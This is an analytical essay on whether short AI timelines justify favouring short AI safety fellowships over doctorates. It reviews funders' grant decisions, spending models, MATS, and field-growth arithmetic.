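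The 80% comes entirely from Ord's own timelines. One reader of *Broad Timelines* gave a 50% chance that AI research would be fully automated within five years, and for that reader the same book would lose half its value.

Ord also points to slow projects that worked. He hesitated to start *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, because AGI might be too close, and he now thinks it was one of the best things he has done. Ten years before the essay, Allan Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. These examples show that worries about time have sometimes been mistaken, but we can't use them to estimate how often slow projects succeed, because people rarely discuss the fields that failed to start.

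He claims that the community probably underrates work that takes five or more years to produce results. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years, it will still be their best option about half the time after they allow for AI timelines, because the best option is often several times better than the second best. He sees many more pleas for work aimed at very short timelines than at long ones, but he has no count of what people are working on and admits that it's hard to know the whole portfolio.

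Todd also concedes that AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which makes direct work more valuable now. In some cases, this matters more than the chance of finishing too late. On his figures, if the field grows by 10–20% a year and the value of extra work falls in proportion, a year's work now is worth 1.6 to 2.5 times as much as the same work in five years. Waiting loses 38–60% of the work's value, compared with 20% from the risk that AI arrives first. So the book example, taken alone, makes slow projects look better than they are.

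Ord's readers raised two objections. The reader with the 50% forecast thought most people should still aim at short timelines. The reader argued that short timelines are riskier, that a world that has changed less is easier to plan for, and that work aimed at short timelines usually stays useful if AI takes longer, whereas work aimed at long timelines is less useful if AI comes soon. This seems right for a research project, but less so for training. Someone who takes a job now can start a doctorate in 2032 if AI still hasn't arrived, but won't finish it until about 2036, and the field can't shorten the training by spending more.

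Another reader doubted Ord's premise that the safety community already hedges well against early AI. The reader thought too many people were researching problems other than alignment without asking how anyone would solve them if time were short, and too few were trying to delay AI.

Ord's median was still 2038 when Wiblin (2026) interviewed him for 80,000 Hours in July. He agreed that work on short timelines has special advantages, and said that governments give short timelines too little attention. But he rejected the advice to do only work that will be useful within a year or two. He wanted people to specialise in different time horizons, so that the field doesn't prepare for only one.

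### Forethought on where effort goes furthest

People who agree on how likely different AI timelines are can still disagree about which ones deserve the most effort. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026) leaves probability aside and compares how much good a given effort would do if companies fully automated AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

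In the 2027 case, one of today's leading American companies probably leads, progress then speeds up suddenly, and governments have done little to prepare. In the 2035 case, society has had years to get used to AI, progress then probably speeds up more gradually, and China has a substantial chance of leading. In the 2045 case, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead, and the safety community has had nearly twenty more years to learn and gather resources than in the 2027 case.

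Forethought concludes that efforts to prevent AI from taking over probably do the most good on timelines of two to ten years, with direct work strongest at the short end and funding at the longer end. If AI research is automated by 2027, skilled people will be scarcer than money, because there is little time to start projects or train researchers and it's hard to find useful ways to grant tens of billions of dollars. With more time, funders can build organisations gradually, and if the acceleration is slower, they are more likely to be able to pay for large amounts of AI labour to work on safety. For efforts to improve futures where humans stay in control, Forethought tentatively favours timelines of more than ten years.

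The advice to focus on short timelines is for researchers and policymakers who already know the field and can do direct work immediately. New graduates usually can't, so the note gives them much less reason to hurry. It lists outreach to school and university students as work that is much less valuable if AI comes in 2027 than in 2035 or 2045.

The comparison also depends on how good the future would be if humans avoided a takeover. Forethought estimates that it would be worth 30–50% more in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case. Someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in 2035 would therefore need to cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in 2027 to do as much good. Two of its researchers produced this range by each guessing four probabilities and multiplying them:

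| Probability of | First researcher, 2027 → 2035 | Second researcher, 2027 → 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% → 80% | 80.1% → 86.5% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% → 96% | 98.5% → 97% |
| Giving power to people with good enough values | 57% → 65% | 16% → 19.5% |
| Avoiding later failures of reflection or cooperation | 50% → 55% | 34.5% → 41.6% |
| Value of 2035 relative to 2027 | 1.29 | 1.54 |

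The two disagree by a factor of more than three about good enough values, and agree only that the chance is somewhat better in 2035. Most of the 30–50% comes from the last two probabilities, which are the hardest to estimate. The first researcher described the numbers for both as "illegible guesses" and added that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put 2027 ahead. They consider the general method more important than the figures, which seems right. The conclusion about direct work and funding depends more on the shortage of skilled people than on this calculation.

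### A formal model of spending

Several people have tried to calculate how quickly funders should spend. The most detailed attempt is by Tristan Cook, who had argued with Lawsen about doctorates, and Guillaume Corlouer. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, imagine a single funder who controls all the money for AI safety and wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. The funder can buy research, buy influence over the companies building AI, or save. In a simplified version with research only, money M and research R change like this:

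dM/dt = rM − x

dR/dt = x^η

Here x is yearly spending, r is the return on savings, and η sets how quickly extra spending stops helping. The chance of success rises slowly with R at first, then steeply, then slowly again. The funder chooses x over time to maximize the average chance of success, with each year weighted by the probability that AGI arrives then.

The full model has around 40 inputs. Cook's main guesses were starting capital of $4 billion, annual returns falling from 20% to 8.5%, and an η of 0.3 for research, which means doubling spending produces only 1.23 times as much research growth. Influence fades with a half-life of about 2.8 years. He discounted later success by 2% a year to account for other disasters. He wrote that he had spent at least five minutes thinking about each input, "sometimes no more".

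These are the best average spending rates for 2022–2030, as a share of the funder's capital each year:

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | about 25% | about 18% | about 15% |
| Medium | about 30% | about 12% | about 10% |
| Hard | about 35% | about 8% | about 5% |

Funders were then spending at most about 3% of their capital a year, so Cook and Corlouer concluded that they should spend faster. In most cases, though, the best schedule did only 5–15% better than simply spending each year's returns. When Cook later allowed for uncertainty about nearly all the inputs, the best fixed rate was 4–6% a year.

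An earlier and simpler model, *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, also favours faster spending when timelines are shorter, but its best rate never exceeds 5% a year, even when the median timeline is only ten years. This is partly because money left over after AGI still has value in that model. In an earlier draft it had none, and the best rates were much higher.

The available funding has changed too. More than half of the wealth behind Cook's $4 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed the month after the paper came out. *Anthropic's ownership is like 10% founder*, a 2026 post, estimates that donors will give AI safety non-profits about $1.6 billion that year, and that more than $100 billion will eventually be available in present value. In Cook and Corlouer's model, a much richer funder should spend a larger share each year. Some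 donors also give reasons for haste that the model handles only crudely. *We need unhobbled donors* (2026) argues that some of what money can buy in 2026 will be unavailable by 2028 because the political opportunities will have passed.

None of this shows that funders should prefer short training. A grant for a four-year doctorate is also money spent early. In both models, money becomes research immediately, with no delay for training, so we can't use them to compare a fellowship with a doctorate. Cook has since confirmed that the main model leaves out labour. It also leaves out research that the funder doesn't pay for, including most academic work. Cook and Corlouer call this second omission the model's biggest weakness for people with long timelines.

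Their second model, which is closer to the question, has a growing stock of resources such as people, skills and trust. The funder can use up some of this stock on direct work that helps immediately but soon goes out of date. With a median timeline of 2030, the best plan uses 5–10% of the stock each year. With a median of 2040 or 2050, it uses no more than about 3% at first. The rest keeps growing, so even with short timelines the field mostly builds capacity.

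However, the stock grows by an assumed 40% a year at first, and the forecast gives AGI very little chance of arriving in the next few years. Cook and Corlouer say that a higher chance would raise early spending. The heaviest use of the stock also begins after AGI's most likely arrival date. One reader of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* found this so counterintuitive that it might count against the model. Waiting that long can make sense if capacity grows faster than the chance of AGI falls, but a field that did so would be gambling heavily on AGI arriving late.

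### Why "some should hurry" doesn't mean everyone should

Short timelines could be a good reason for many people to skip doctorates without being a good reason for the whole field to do so. The thousandth person to take a fast route usually adds less than the first, because the best projects, mentors and applicants are already taken. As more people take fast routes, the next slow project starts to look better than the next fast one.

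Ord worked out a simple case of this in a comment on *Which questions can't we punt?*, a 2026 post about leaving some research for future AI systems to do. Suppose some work has a 50% chance of proving unnecessary. If returns are logarithmic, as Cotton-Barratt assumed, the field should do half as much of it as it would if the work were certain to be needed. If the chance is 90%, it should do a tenth as much. So when work might prove unnecessary, the field should usually reduce it rather than drop it.

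The same reasoning applies to slow training. The table gives the best share of total effort to put into slow projects when fast projects pay off now and equally valuable slow ones pay off only if AI takes more than five years. It uses the constant-risk model from the individual case, and its columns are ordered from fast to slow diminishing returns.

| Half-life | Chance that the slow project is in time | Logarithmic returns | Square-root returns | Returns to the power 0.8 |
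|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 71% | 41% | 33% | 15% |
| 5 years | 50% | 33% | 20% | 3% |
| 3 years | 31% | 24% | 9% | 0.3% |

With a half-life of five years, the slow share could reasonably be a third or almost nothing, depending on how quickly returns diminish. If returns didn't diminish, everything should go to the fast projects. Cook and Corlouer guess that returns to research spending grow as spending to the power of 0.3, which would give a slow share of 27%. The equivalent number for people in training matters as much as the timeline, but nobody has measured it.

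The table also assumes that slow and fast projects are equally valuable if both finish in time. If slow projects are twice as valuable, a five-year half-life gives an even split between the two, regardless of how quickly returns diminish. The value of each kind of training may also depend on how much there is of the other. If Lawsen is right that a field full of junior people needs more research leads, adding people through fellowships can strengthen the case for slower training.

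These shares are for the whole field, including the governments and universities that already pay for many doctorates. If enough of those doctorates are in AI safety, a charitable funder should put all its money into fast routes, since the field will still have both. If not, the funder may need to pay for some safety doctorates itself. It can't tell which case applies from its AI timelines alone.

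Slow training does not have to happen at a university. Someone could spend five years learning under a good mentor in a company, and the portfolio argument would support that just as well. Universities also do fast work through their professors and postdocs. Ord suggested in 2014 that early research might make the subject respectable enough to attract many mainstream academics, who would then do far more of the work than the original group could. A field that left universities because doctorates are slow would also give up the chance to attract those academics.

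## What funders paid for and the reasons they gave

Several charitable funders have had to choose between paying for long and short training. The largest is Open Philanthropy, which began funding AI safety in 2015 and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from the foundation Good Ventures.

In their public statements, these funders rarely connected AI timelines with the length of training. They gave other reasons when they preferred shorter grants, and they mostly mentioned timelines to explain something else, such as why they wanted to start new organisations quickly.

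| Date | Decision | Were AI timelines a stated reason? |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–2022 | Open Philanthropy supports doctoral students | No |
| 2020 onwards | Open Philanthropy pays for career changes, mostly for less than a year | No |
| 2022 | An Open Philanthropy team puts saving time ahead of saving money | No |
| 2023 | Open Philanthropy closes a two-year fellowship in favour of shorter grants | No |
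| 2025 | Open Philanthropy offers $40 million for technical research, including at universities | One of several |
| 2025–26 | Coefficient Giving builds a team for short-timelines projects | Yes |
| 2026 | Coefficient Giving puts more effort into starting organisations | One of several |
| 2026 | The Long-Term Future Fund closes, and its successor favours new projects | No |
| 2026 | The Future of Life Institute pauses its doctoral fellowships | No |

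A "no" means only that the funder gave other reasons or none. Staff may have had short timelines in mind without writing it down.

### The fellowship for doctoral students

The Open Phil AI Fellowship is the clearest evidence that not all AI safety funders avoided universities. Bergal's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2021) invited applications for the last round. It offered students up to five years of support, with possible renewal. Each year they would receive a $40,000 stipend, their tuition and fees, and $10,000 for travel, equipment and other research costs. In 2019, Rutgers GradFund listed the same amounts, paid through the fifth year of a doctorate.

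| Class | Students | Already doing a doctorate | Estimated cost | Applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | 6 | $1.245 million | more than 180 |
| 2019 | 8 | 7 | $2.325 million | more than 175 |
| 2020 | 10 | 10 | $2.3 million | more than 380 |
| 2021 | 5 | 4 | $1.3 million | 397 |
| 2022 | 11 | 8 | $1.84 million | not stated |

That makes 41 students for about $9 million, or roughly $220,000 each. The costs are estimates, because Open Philanthropy couldn't know future tuition fees or exchange rates. Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* (2018) gives the 2018 figure as $1.135 million, and Open Philanthropy's total is now $110,000 higher.

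The 2021 total differs between sources. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2021 Class* (2021) lists $1 million for four students but profiles five. Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2021 Class* (2021) lists $1.3 million for five. The difference is about one student's funding, so perhaps one of the five gave up the money and Open Philanthropy corrected the total but not the profiles.

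The 2022 class of eleven students was the largest but cost Open Philanthropy only about $167,000 per student. One reason, according to its *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2022 Class* (2022), is that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, paid half the cost for five of them. Another is that some students had little of their doctorate left. One of them, Adam Gleave, whose essay later recommended doctorates to newcomers, was already in his fifth year.

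Open Philanthropy chose students for their academic ability, careful reasoning and interest in making the long-term effects of AI a central focus of their research. It wanted to support a few promising people and build a community in which they could argue about which research mattered. In its description of the fellowship, Open Philanthropy saw "a reasonable chance" of AI far more capable than any group of humans "in the next few decades". That was a reason to care about the subject, but a funder that expected to have decades had little reason to hurry or to worry about the length of a five-year doctorate.

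However, the fellowship is weaker evidence in favour of doctorates than it first appears, because 35 of the 41 students had already started one. Bergal's call also welcomed people who had other funding. For most of the students, Open Philanthropy was trying to influence what they did with their doctorate, not deciding whether they should do one.

Catherine Olsson, who worked on the Open Phil AI Fellowship, said that most of the fellows were not early-career AI safety researchers. Noam Brown, listed in Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* (2018), had built the first AI to beat top humans at no-limit poker. Aidan Gomez, listed in Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class* (2019), was working on scaling neural networks towards trillions of parameters. Other fellows' work was closer to safety. Among the ten students Open Philanthropy chose in 2020, Dan Hendrycks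 was testing how well models matched human values, and Ethan Perez was looking for ways to train AI to answer questions that people can't.

The last grants listed in Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* are for the 2022 class. Five years of support for a student who started that year would run until 2027. Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have published a reason for ending the programme, so its end isn't good evidence that the funder had come to see doctorates as too slow.

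### Saving time instead of money

Shortly before Open Philanthropy announced that last class, another of its teams explained a change of approach that people could easily mistake for a response to short timelines. The team tried to increase the number of people working on risks to humanity's long-term future. Claire Zabel, who ran it, wrote in *Update from Open Philanthropy’s Longtermist EA Movement-Building team* (2022) that it now usually put "time-effectiveness" ahead of "cost-effectiveness", meaning it would try to get more good work out of each hour its staff and grantees put in, even if this cost more money.

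Zabel thought most projects in the field lacked suitable staff who shared its aims, while the available money had grown quickly. Her team had committed about $17 million in 2019 and $60 million in 2021. It had also found that its earlier grants were bringing in promising people at a reasonable rate, so it could learn less from evaluating the same organisations again. It therefore started spending more time on new programmes through which individuals could apply for fairly short-term support.

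Zabel compared career advice with scholarships. When Open Philanthropy funds 80,000 Hours, part of the money pays for advisers who talk to people about their careers. Scholarships are also meant to get people into useful work, but they do it mostly with cash. She thought scholarships usually achieved less per dollar but could achieve more per hour of skilled labour, which the field lacked.

This isn't an argument for short training, because a doctorate can do well by the same measure. A university supervisor mentors the doctoral student, whereas a short fellowship takes up the time of experienced safety researchers. A doctorate does take several years of the student's own time, which is a drawback if the student could already be doing useful work, but that would be true whether timelines are short or long.

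Zabel also expected her team to spend more time over the next few years on projects for high-school students. A sixteen-year-old the team reached in 2022 would typically finish a bachelor's degree in about 2028 and an American computing doctorate in about 2034. Such outreach makes sense mainly for people who think there is a good chance that advanced AI is at least several years away.

The post discusses AI risk, but Zabel worries in it about how badly things might go rather than how soon. She admitted flinching away from a view she had heard from people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that most or all plans for aligning AI had little hope of success. She worried that fear might make her underestimate how likely it was to be true. She didn't give short AI timelines as a reason for valuing time over money.

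Her reason also depended on money staying plentiful. She had pointed applicants to another source of grants, the FTX Foundation's Future Fund, but FTX collapsed that November. After the collapse, a surplus of money could no longer be a reason for haste, although short timelines still would have been.

### Grants that last months

Open Philanthropy came closest to rejecting long grants when it closed its Century Fellowship in September 2023. The fellowship gave people early in their careers at least $100,000 a year for two years and let them choose their own projects. In Coefficient Giving's *The Century Fellowship*, the funder explained that grants that were shorter, tied to specific activities, or both now made more sense in almost all cases, so running a separate programme was an inefficient use of staff time. It said the decision had little to do with recent changes in available funding,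 and it didn't mention AI timelines.

Even this wasn't a decision against doctorates. A doctorate is a specific activity, and the Century Fellowship had never covered tuition. The funder referred graduate students who needed money for tuition to its career development and transition funding, which covered it.

That programme has supported people since at least 2020. Open Philanthropy previously called it the early-career funding program, then renamed it to make clear that older people could apply too. Most of its grants last less than a year, with doctorates the main exception, and people generally shouldn't expect a second grant. The funder's examples of possible applicants include:

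- a physics graduate with a doctorate who wants six months to study machine learning and try interpretability projects;
- a software engineer who wants three months to earn information-security certificates;
- a final-year undergraduate who wants to do a master's degree or doctorate in machine learning to work on AI safety.

The programme's rules could lead to mostly short grants even if its staff had no view on timelines. Open Philanthropy wanted to pay only where its money would make a difference, and warned that it might turn down promising applicants who had equivalent support elsewhere. Doctorates often have other funding, but very few organisations will pay an engineer to leave a job and study alone for three months. A doctoral student could still qualify if their existing funding required a lot of teaching or restricted their research topic. The AI Fellowship had been much less strict,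 since it accepted students whose costs someone else already covered.

Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* lists four past recipients with different kinds of grants. Bryce Cai received three to six months of support to move into AI safety, and estimated that the move would otherwise have happened several months later. Robi Rahman received four months of support for part-time study and internships. Alexandra Souly used her grant for a master's degree and a summer of study, and Cecil Abungu had a year of research funding before a second grant supported his doctorate at Cambridge. Coefficient Giving presumably chose people whose grants had gone well, so these cases say little about the average grant. Cai's estimate is still interesting because it compares the result with what would have happened without the money, and the estimated benefit was months rather than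 years.

The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants between 2017 and 2026, worth just under $35 million in total, according to EA Funds, which ran it. The average grant was a little over $40,000, compared with $220,000 for each student in the AI Fellowship. Some grants paid people to study AI safety or machine learning on their own for a few months. With its budget, the fund could pay for many grants of that kind but few complete doctorates, whatever its managers thought about AI timelines.

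### Timelines enter the record

Timelines became much more prominent in 2025. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered about $40 million over five months for technical work in 21 areas. One reason the funder gave was that many AI researchers and developers expected human-level AI within a decade. It thought it prudent to prepare for the chance that AI could automate most of what today's knowledge workers do "in just a few years". It had also seen many researchers move into safety and do valuable work, and thought there was plenty left for others to do.

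Despite these timelines, Open Philanthropy's call offered start-up money for new academic laboratories, even to people still looking for a faculty job. A professor who opened a laboratory in autumn 2026 and took on a doctoral student straight away would see that student graduate in about 2032. The call also offered money for single projects lasting six months to two years.

The call also addressed an objection similar to the one about doctorates. Basic research often takes years or decades to produce anything useful, which seems too long if powerful AI is near. Open Philanthropy replied that there might still be time if AI took many years to reach dangerously superhuman abilities, or if society chose to slow its development. If neither happened, increasingly capable AI assistants might speed up the research, and early work could help make those assistants reliable.

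The first two replies apply equally well to training, but the third is less helpful. If AI assistants do most of the research, a student who is only in the third year of a doctorate when those assistants appear may have missed the chance to lay the groundwork. But people who can judge the quality of an AI's research may be in great demand. The call was about research, not training, so it left this question open.

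Technical safety grants grew from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Alexander Berger, the chief executive, wrote that better AI had made experiments easier, so the main shortages were now money and people rather than useful research approaches.

Berger also admitted that people with short timelines had been much more accurate than he had. He had begun each of the last few years half expecting progress to slow, but it kept going. He wrote that the organisation's leaders had been paying more attention to short timelines in recent months and wanted to act more urgently across its grants. He still described a "diversified approach", meaning support for work that would be useful in many futures.

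Berger's account of the past included a good argument for patience. He wrote that early grants compound and that people tend to underestimate what they can achieve in five or ten years. One of his examples was MATS, a short training program that began as a student side project and received $250,000 from Open Philanthropy in 2019. That same year, Open Philanthropy committed more than nine times as much to eight doctoral students. In a footnote, Berger wondered whether patience would remain such good advice as AI speeds up.

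Zabel now leads the most explicit response to short timelines. Her team looks for and starts projects that would be especially helpful if transformative AI came soon, according to Coefficient Giving's *Claire Zabel*. In 2022 she argued for saving time because labour was scarce, and her current work doesn't show what timelines she expected then.

In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a post advertising jobs on its AI teams, Coefficient Giving also gave shorter timelines as a reason its staff had put more effort into finding founders and helping them start new projects. Another reason was that they had failed to get good applications for many of the projects they wanted to see. Finding founders takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications, so they closed one of their open calls to free up time for it.

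This shift changed how grantmakers find projects, not how newcomers train. A reader asked why a shortage of grantmakers should leave money unspent when MATS and several other organisations could each absorb another $10 million. The reply was that some organisations wanted a wider mix of donors, others would use extra money less well than Coefficient Giving required, and others were still waiting to be reviewed. Coefficient Giving had about $1 billion to spend on AI in 2026 but was short of staff time, much as it had been in 2022.

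Coefficient Giving's programmes also differ in how urgent they make things seem. *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* describes the arrival of transformative AI as possible in the "coming decades", though that wording may be old. The career-transition programme was still open in May 2026, when Coefficient Giving began reviewing applications jointly with BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs AI safety courses. Its list of example applicants still began with the undergraduate who wants a doctorate. Shorter timelines had changed how the funder worked, but it hadn't stopped paying for doctorates.

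### Two programmes wind down

When the Long-Term Future Fund closed in 2026, EA Funds replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, explaining that the old fund had been closely tied to the people who ran it. The new fund strongly emphasises speed, mainly because EA Funds expects donations to AI causes to grow enormously and wants more organisations to exist before the money arrives. It cites an estimate of $37–100 billion a year in extra giving from AI wealth, and an argument that the next 12 to 18 months will matter most for getting ready.

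EA Funds worries that people who can't get funding quickly will choose "safer options", such as a PhD or a secure but less useful job. It presents the doctorate as a fallback for people who need an income, not as training that takes too long. EA Funds also thinks the field already has plenty of fellowships, courses and grants for self-study, but far fewer ways to help people found organisations. Individuals can still apply, but the fund's priorities may leave less money for training of any length.

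The Future of Life Institute has supported doctoral students and postdocs since 2021. According to the institute's *PhD Fellows*, its main doctoral fellowship was for people who planned to work on AI existential safety, and for existing students who would otherwise lack funding to do so. It also ran doctoral fellowships on US-China AI governance. The last deadline for both types of doctoral fellowship was 21 November 2025, and the postdoctoral deadline was 5 January 2026.

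The Future of Life Institute won't take fellowship applications in autumn 2026. In *Fellowships*, it describes this as "a pause to reflect on the program" and reassess its direction, and gives no date for a decision. It says it is immensely proud of the fellows and doesn't suggest that doctorates take too long. If anything, its general case for safety research weighs against that view, because it argues that the research may take decades and people should therefore start now.

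Short timelines became more common in 2025 and 2026 and may have contributed to the pause. Cost, results or a change in priorities could also have led the institute to reassess a five-year-old programme, and it hasn't said which of these reasons applied. Students who would have applied can still ask Coefficient Giving for a career-development grant, provided they don't already have equivalent funding.

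## Why organisers built short fellowships and laboratories hired without doctorates

Organisers of short fellowships have said more about AI timelines than their funders have. MATS is the most useful case because its leaders have published so much of their reasoning. It had 446 alumni by January 2026, according to *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with MATS co-director Ryan Kidd.

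### How long MATS takes

Kidd was one of five participants in the pilot. He told Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that the group spent six weeks in a part-time online reading group and then two months on research projects. By 2023 MATS lasted two months, with a four-month extension for some fellows, because two months was sometimes too short to tell who was promising.

The programme has since become longer. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, the winter 2027 fellows will work full time for 12 weeks and can then apply for an extension of 6 or 12 months, which requires a strong project and their mentor's endorsement. MATS told applicants for autumn 2026 that more than 80% of fellows receive an extension, so most can expect to spend about nine to fifteen months in the programme.

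That's still much shorter than a doctorate. But the extension grew from four months to as many as twelve while many people in the field were shortening their timelines, which suggests the organisation didn't care only about speed.

Fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, twice the minimum that Gleave thinks most people need. Most also meet weekly with a research manager, who helps them plan and get past obstacles.

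For many fellows, MATS isn't an alternative to a doctorate. In 2023 the median fellow was a master's or doctoral student, about 10% were postdocs and 10% were undergraduates. By January 2026 the median age was 27, about 15% had a doctorate and about 20% had no degree yet. MATS also counts it as a success when former fellows return to universities and do more alignment work there.

### Why MATS wanted many people working at once

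In May 2023, MATS published *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns* in response to complaints that programmes like it were growing the field too quickly. Critics feared that there wouldn't be enough jobs, that some trainees would end up making AI more powerful, and that newcomers who deferred too much to their mentors would lower the standard of debate.

Most of the answers in the post are not about time. MATS thought most of its fellows would have worked in machine learning anyway. It also guessed that one additional typical fellow working on safety was worth five to ten additional typical researchers working on AI capabilities, partly because safety had more easy problems left to solve.

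According to a reply under the post, written on behalf of MATS, the programme had been trying since summer 2022 to "parallelize" AI safety as much as was prudent with the mentors and applicants available, by having many people pursue different lines of research at once. If timelines were longer, more careful serial research would seem prudent, because rapid growth carries the risks the critics described. Shortening timelines had therefore made MATS's goals more important, although its managers hadn't changed their own timelines much, since these were already fairly short.

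This is unusually direct evidence that timelines shaped a training programme, because MATS also described what would make sense if AI were further away. But it's a reason to have more researchers soon, not necessarily to shorten each person's training. A field can also get more researchers working in parallel by recruiting people who already have doctorates in other subjects, as MATS sometimes does.

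Three days after the post, Kidd (2023), in *Parallelizing AI alignment research*, listed five reasons for more parallel work:

- The existing teams may not have enough time to do the research in sequence.
- The field should pursue several agendas that would fail for different reasons.
- Researchers haven't settled on a basic approach, so the field needs more plans, especially for the worst case.
- New funders need knowledgeable technical leaders who care about safety, and may choose worse people if they can't find any.
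- Alignment organisations should stay small, because they lose focus when they outgrow their ability to manage research.

Only the first is about timelines. Someone who expected AGI in 2070 could accept the other four and still want something like MATS.

Kidd then argued that the main obstacle to parallel work was a shortage of good research leads. Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, had shrunk partly because it couldn't train or hire more research managers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had hired five people as soon as one new lead joined, despite a long hiring freeze. Kidd thought engineers were easier to train because coding bootcamps need machine-learning tutors, who are plentiful, rather than scarce alignment researchers.

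This is close to the view of Gleave and colleagues, and Kidd even recommended an "academic cohort", in which researchers with different views criticise each other's ideas. But Kidd thought newcomers could advance faster by absorbing a mentor's way of thinking, including unwritten knowledge, though he didn't say how long this would take. If Gleave and colleagues are right that it takes about five years to become a research lead, even fifteen months at MATS is only a quarter of the training.

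Producing researchers quickly also doesn't help if nobody can employ them. Kidd recalled that in the summer of 2022, when money was plentiful, many people moved to the San Francisco Bay Area to work on AI safety and very few got jobs. He thought they had come about two years too early.

Kidd later argued in *AI safety undervalues founders* that the field had become too afraid of growth. He recalled an influential 2022 memo that warned against building a mass movement because it would dilute the field's quality. The leading AI companies then grew two- to threefold a year, apparently without worrying about dilution. Their growth is a good reason to think the safety field will fall behind if it grows slowly, but it is weaker evidence that fast growth is harmless. A company finds out fairly quickly whether its products work, whereas alignment lacks "ground truth", according to Kidd's own 2023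 memo, which lists this as a reason that research leads matter so much.

### Kidd's growth argument

In 2024 Kidd gave a talk to the AI Alignment Network in Japan that quantified the need for growth. Kidd's slides, *AI Safety Fieldbuilding*, summarise the mission in three lines: AGI may be dangerous and near, AI safety is short of talent, and "We can help!"

He used a definition of AGI from Metaculus that requires a system to assemble a model car, score well on two tests of knowledge and programming, and pass for human in a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose it as an AI. The Metaculus forecast for such a system was September 2031. He expected transformative AI around 2039, and defined it as AI that makes the economy grow by 20–30% a year.

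Kidd said that if making AI safe is as hard as the Apollo moon programme, it might take around 90,000 scientists and engineers. The field was growing by 28% a year, far too slowly to reach that size in time.

The arithmetic needs a starting number. McAleese (2022), in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, counted about 400 people, of whom 300 did technical research. When Vaipan, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, asked for a newer figure in early 2024, McAleese suggested applying the 28% growth rate from the 2022 post. Eighteen months of growth at that rate gives about 580 people. The time needed to reach 90,000 is then:

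ln(90,000 / 580) / ln(1.28) ≈ 20.4 years

That means 2044. By September 2031, the field would have only about 3,700 people.

A later count makes little difference unless the growth rate also changes. McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field had the equivalent of 1,100 full-time workers in September 2025, including 600 in technical research. The table starts from that number.

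| Growth per year | Basis for the rate | When the field reaches 90,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | McAleese's 2025 estimate for technical staff | 2048 |
| 28% | The rate in Kidd's talk | 2043 |
| 40% | The rise from 400 people in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025 | Late 2038 |
| 108% | The rate needed to meet the 2031 date | September 2031 |

The 40% growth figure may be too high, because some of the increase could come from more thorough counting. The count of 1,100 people may be too low, since a university technical safety researcher commented that it leaves out many people whose employers don't call themselves AI safety organisations. But the starting number matters far less than the growth rate. If the true number were twice as high, growth of 28% a year would reach the target less than three years sooner.

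If a field more than doubles every year for six years, as in the last row, about 97% of the people in it at the end will have joined within the last five. Hardly any of them would have had time to finish an American doctorate after joining, so they would have to learn quickly or arrive with most of the skills they need.

#### What the Apollo comparison supports

Apollo shows that a technical workforce can grow much faster than 28% a year. According to American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*, the programme's contractor workforce grew from 36,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965, which is about 60% a year. NASA's own staff grew from 10,000 to 36,000 between 1960 and 1966.

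However, NASA didn't get most of these people by training beginners. It decided early on to rely on companies and universities that already employed skilled researchers and technicians. The precedent therefore supports recruiting experienced people from other fields at least as well as it supports short courses for new graduates. NASA also paid for slow training, supporting graduate students for three years each, even though President Kennedy wanted astronauts on the moon by the end of the decade.

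We can learn much less from the number 90,000. Apollo employed about 400,000 people, and AP lists mechanics, divers, seamstresses and secretaries among them. Kidd sensibly counts only the scientists and engineers, but 90,000 is still the workforce of a project to design and build enormous machines. AI safety might need far fewer people, or it might depend on a few ideas that a larger workforce wouldn't find any sooner. Apollo's managers also had a clear goal and could divide the work into parts, while Kidd thinks alignment still needs more plans. He told his audience he didn't perfectly agree with the model behind the comparison but found it useful.

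The need for human researchers could also shrink. Kidd said in January 2026 that the safety community was putting most of its money and people into building AI systems that speed up alignment research. If those systems do much of the work, 90,000 human researchers may be the wrong target even if the problem is as hard as Apollo.

Fellowships could still make the field grow noticeably faster. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site, the summer 2026 MATS cohort has 120 fellows and 100 mentors. MATS moved to three cohorts a year in 2026. If every cohort were that large, MATS alone would train 360 people a year, about a third of the field's 2025 size. Some fellows already work in safety and others leave, so the field would grow by less than that. The supply of mentors also limits growth, because mentors must already be experienced researchers.

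In the January 2026 interview, Kidd said that "a strong option for many people" was to stay in academia and get a PhD, because people who come to MATS with research experience do much better on average. He said this even though he took 2033 as a reasonable median for AGI, with a 20% chance by 2028, and wanted people to concentrate on the years before 2033, partly because AGI may be more dangerous if it comes sooner. He compared MATS to an index fund that holds many different bets, including some that would normally take decades. He thought those bets could succeed even if AGI comes early, because AI labour might compress decades of technical work into a much shorter time.

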